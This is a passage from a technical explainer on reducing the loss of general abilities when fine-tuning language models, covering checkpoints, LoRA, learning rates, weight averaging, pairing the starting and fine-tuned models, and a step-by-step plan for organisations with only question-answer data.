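Jin and colleagues tested how much of the loss from supervised fine-tuning reinforcement learning can reverse. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning traces and tracked its average score on six tests outside mathematics. The average fell from 55.26 at the best checkpoint to 51.11 at the end of supervised training, then recovered to 54.64 after reinforcement learning on mathematics. But the model's score for following instructions, such as those about format, fell from 61.37 to 52.13 and recovered only to 52.31. In their card game, reinforcement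 learning helped only when it started from intermediate checkpoints, which solved roughly 40% to 80% of the problems under the original rules. It rarely beat the best checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning.

Saving checkpoints during fine-tuning and testing them on other tasks can therefore prevent some of the loss with fewer resources. However, the checkpoint that does best on other tasks is often not the best on the new one. In the Qwen experiment, that checkpoint averaged 59.68 on mathematics, compared with 62.47 at the end of supervised training.

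### Limiting the change to the weights

LoRA doesn't reliably prevent the loss, as *HyperRepair* showed for code, although many organisations use it in the hope that training fewer parameters will protect the rest of the model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that GSM8K accuracy fell significantly in six of eight models fine-tuned with LoRA on data about human cognition. The drop was 25 points in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 12 points in one with 14 billion.

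A lower learning rate usually reduces forgetting, but it can also reduce accuracy on the new task. When Chen and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth, their models forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Qwen2.5-3B was an exception and learned iGSM without this loss of accuracy.

A lower learning rate can do more harm than a higher one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that one pass of training on reasoning data at a low rate reduced Qwen3-14B-Base's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 37.5% to 34.4%, while one pass at five times that rate raised it to 42.2%. The model's instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 40.5% at the low rate and to 54.3% at the higher rate. Perhaps the model had only half learned its new way of responding at the low rate. A second pass at that rate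 raised its coding score to 38.2% but hardly improved its instruction following. It is safest to try several rates and test the results of each.

Freezing the lower layers helped to preserve facts and refusals, but Zheng and colleagues did not test its effect on multi-step reasoning or code.

Averaging the fine-tuned weights with earlier ones has better evidence behind it. In Kleiman and colleagues' method, training pauses at intervals and replaces the current weights $\theta$ with

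$$\theta \leftarrow \beta a + (1-\beta)\,\theta$$

where $a$ is the saved checkpoint from before the new task and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each average removes a share $\beta$ of the distance the weights have moved. Training then continues from the averaged model, which lets it relearn what the new task needs.

They tested this on the mathematics-trained Qwen3-1.7B, which then learned legal tasks with short responses. A larger total weight on the old checkpoint protected mathematics better but slowed the learning of law:

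| Total weight on the old checkpoint | GSM8K | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.93% | 91.22% |
| 0.75 | 73.04% | 88.05% |

With a weight of 0.90, GSM8K accuracy ended 0.4 points below its level before the legal training, while accuracy on the legal tasks rose by almost 46 points. Averaging once at the end preserved about as much mathematical accuracy as averaging during training with the same total weight, but accuracy on the legal tasks was about two points lower. Averaging made only a modest difference to mathematical accuracy here because this copy lost little even without it. The effect was larger in Llama 2 7B, where averaging prevented much of the loss.

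Averaging needs room for a second copy of the trainable weights but no old training data. On a series of four text-classification tasks, it took 117.5 seconds, compared with 133.0 for replay, which mixes examples from earlier tasks into the training data. Accuracy was about the same, at 78.4% for averaging and 78.8% for replay, and combining the two gave 79.8%. With LoRA, averaging did better than replay at 14 billion parameters, but methods that used replay sometimes did better with smaller models.

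With LoRA, a simple form of averaging takes almost no extra computation. Because the original weights stay fixed, multiplying the added matrices' combined contribution by 0.5 gives exactly the midpoint between the starting model and the fine-tuned one. An organisation can therefore test several multipliers without retraining.

### Keeping both models

The starting model still has the abilities that fine-tuning damaged, so an organisation can keep it and use both models. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) first give a question to the fine-tuned model. They then give the starting model the same question, the fine-tuned model's response, and an instruction to use that response unless it contains a definite error.

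Across 19 pairs of models, fine-tuning had lowered scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points on general abilities, including following instructions, answering questions about a text and planning. Using both models in each pair recovered 94.2% of this loss and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning. Writing code was one of the skills that fine-tuning had improved, so the study did not test whether the method restores lost programming ability.

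Sixteen of the fine-tuned models specialised in mathematics or code, and most of these had learned from long reasoning traces. The other three are closer to the case of direct answers. They estimated the nutrients in a meal and gave a brief explanation with four numbers. After fine-tuning, they treated many requests that had nothing to do with food as meals:

| Nutrition models | Starting models | Fine-tuned models | Both together |
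|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in nutrient estimates (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Recognised that a request was not about food | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |
| Answered in the language of the question | 77.3% | 1.9% | 73.7% |

For the mathematics and coding models, the second response added at most 13% to the tokens generated, because the first was so long. For the nutrition model, the first response averaged 415 tokens and the second 823, so the second added 198%. An organisation that chose direct answers to save computation would lose most of that saving. It would also have to run two models, although they can share the original weights if the fine-tuning uses LoRA.

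The starting model may rely too heavily on the fine-tuned model's answers. Tang and colleagues tried the method with models whose safety training had been deliberately removed. The starting models gave harmful responses to 17.4% of dangerous requests on their own, and to 62.3% when given the altered models' responses. A bare number could cause a similar problem. If the fine-tuned model answers the airline question with "4,100", the starting model has no steps to check and may accept it. An instruction to solve the problem independently before comparing answers might help, but the study did not test one.

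A simpler option is to send lookups to the fine-tuned model and calculations to the starting model. This fails when one question needs both models' strengths. On mathematics problems with strict format rules, always choosing the better of the two models' responses would have given a correct answer in the required format on 27.2% of questions. Combining the models did so on 30.7%.

### What to do with only question-answer pairs

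The steps below start with those that need the fewest resources. They combine methods that researchers tested separately, so the tests before and after training are essential.

1. **Test the starting model.** Set aside some lookups, some calculations from the same data, and general problems such as GSM8K and MBPP. Ask each question once with no instruction about form and once with a request for steps or a program. Record accuracy, the share of responses that contain steps, the executable code ratio and, for a reasoning model, the valid reasoning rate.
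2. **Try a better prompt.** Add two or more worked examples and, where possible, a Python interpreter. If the results are good enough, there is no need to fine-tune.
3. **Have the model write the missing steps.** Let it answer each training question about eight times, using steps or a program, and keep responses that reach the known answer. Read a sample to check the reasoning. Keep direct answers for simple lookups, with an instruction that asks for them.
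4. **Train cautiously.** Use LoRA, try several learning rates and save checkpoints. Generate new responses before each further pass through the data.
5. **Repeat the first tests on each checkpoint.** Choose one that has improved on the new task and still writes steps and working programs when a question needs them. If none has, try reducing the strength of the LoRA matrices.
6. **Find out what kind of loss remains.** If the model no longer writes steps, supply the first words of a solution. If it then succeeds, retrain it briefly on the starting model's correct solutions. If it still fails, try the same retraining before concluding that the ability has gone, and send calculations to the starting model in the meantime.
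7. **Consider execution rewards last.** They are worth trying when the model writes programs that run and gets some, but not nearly all, of the answers right.
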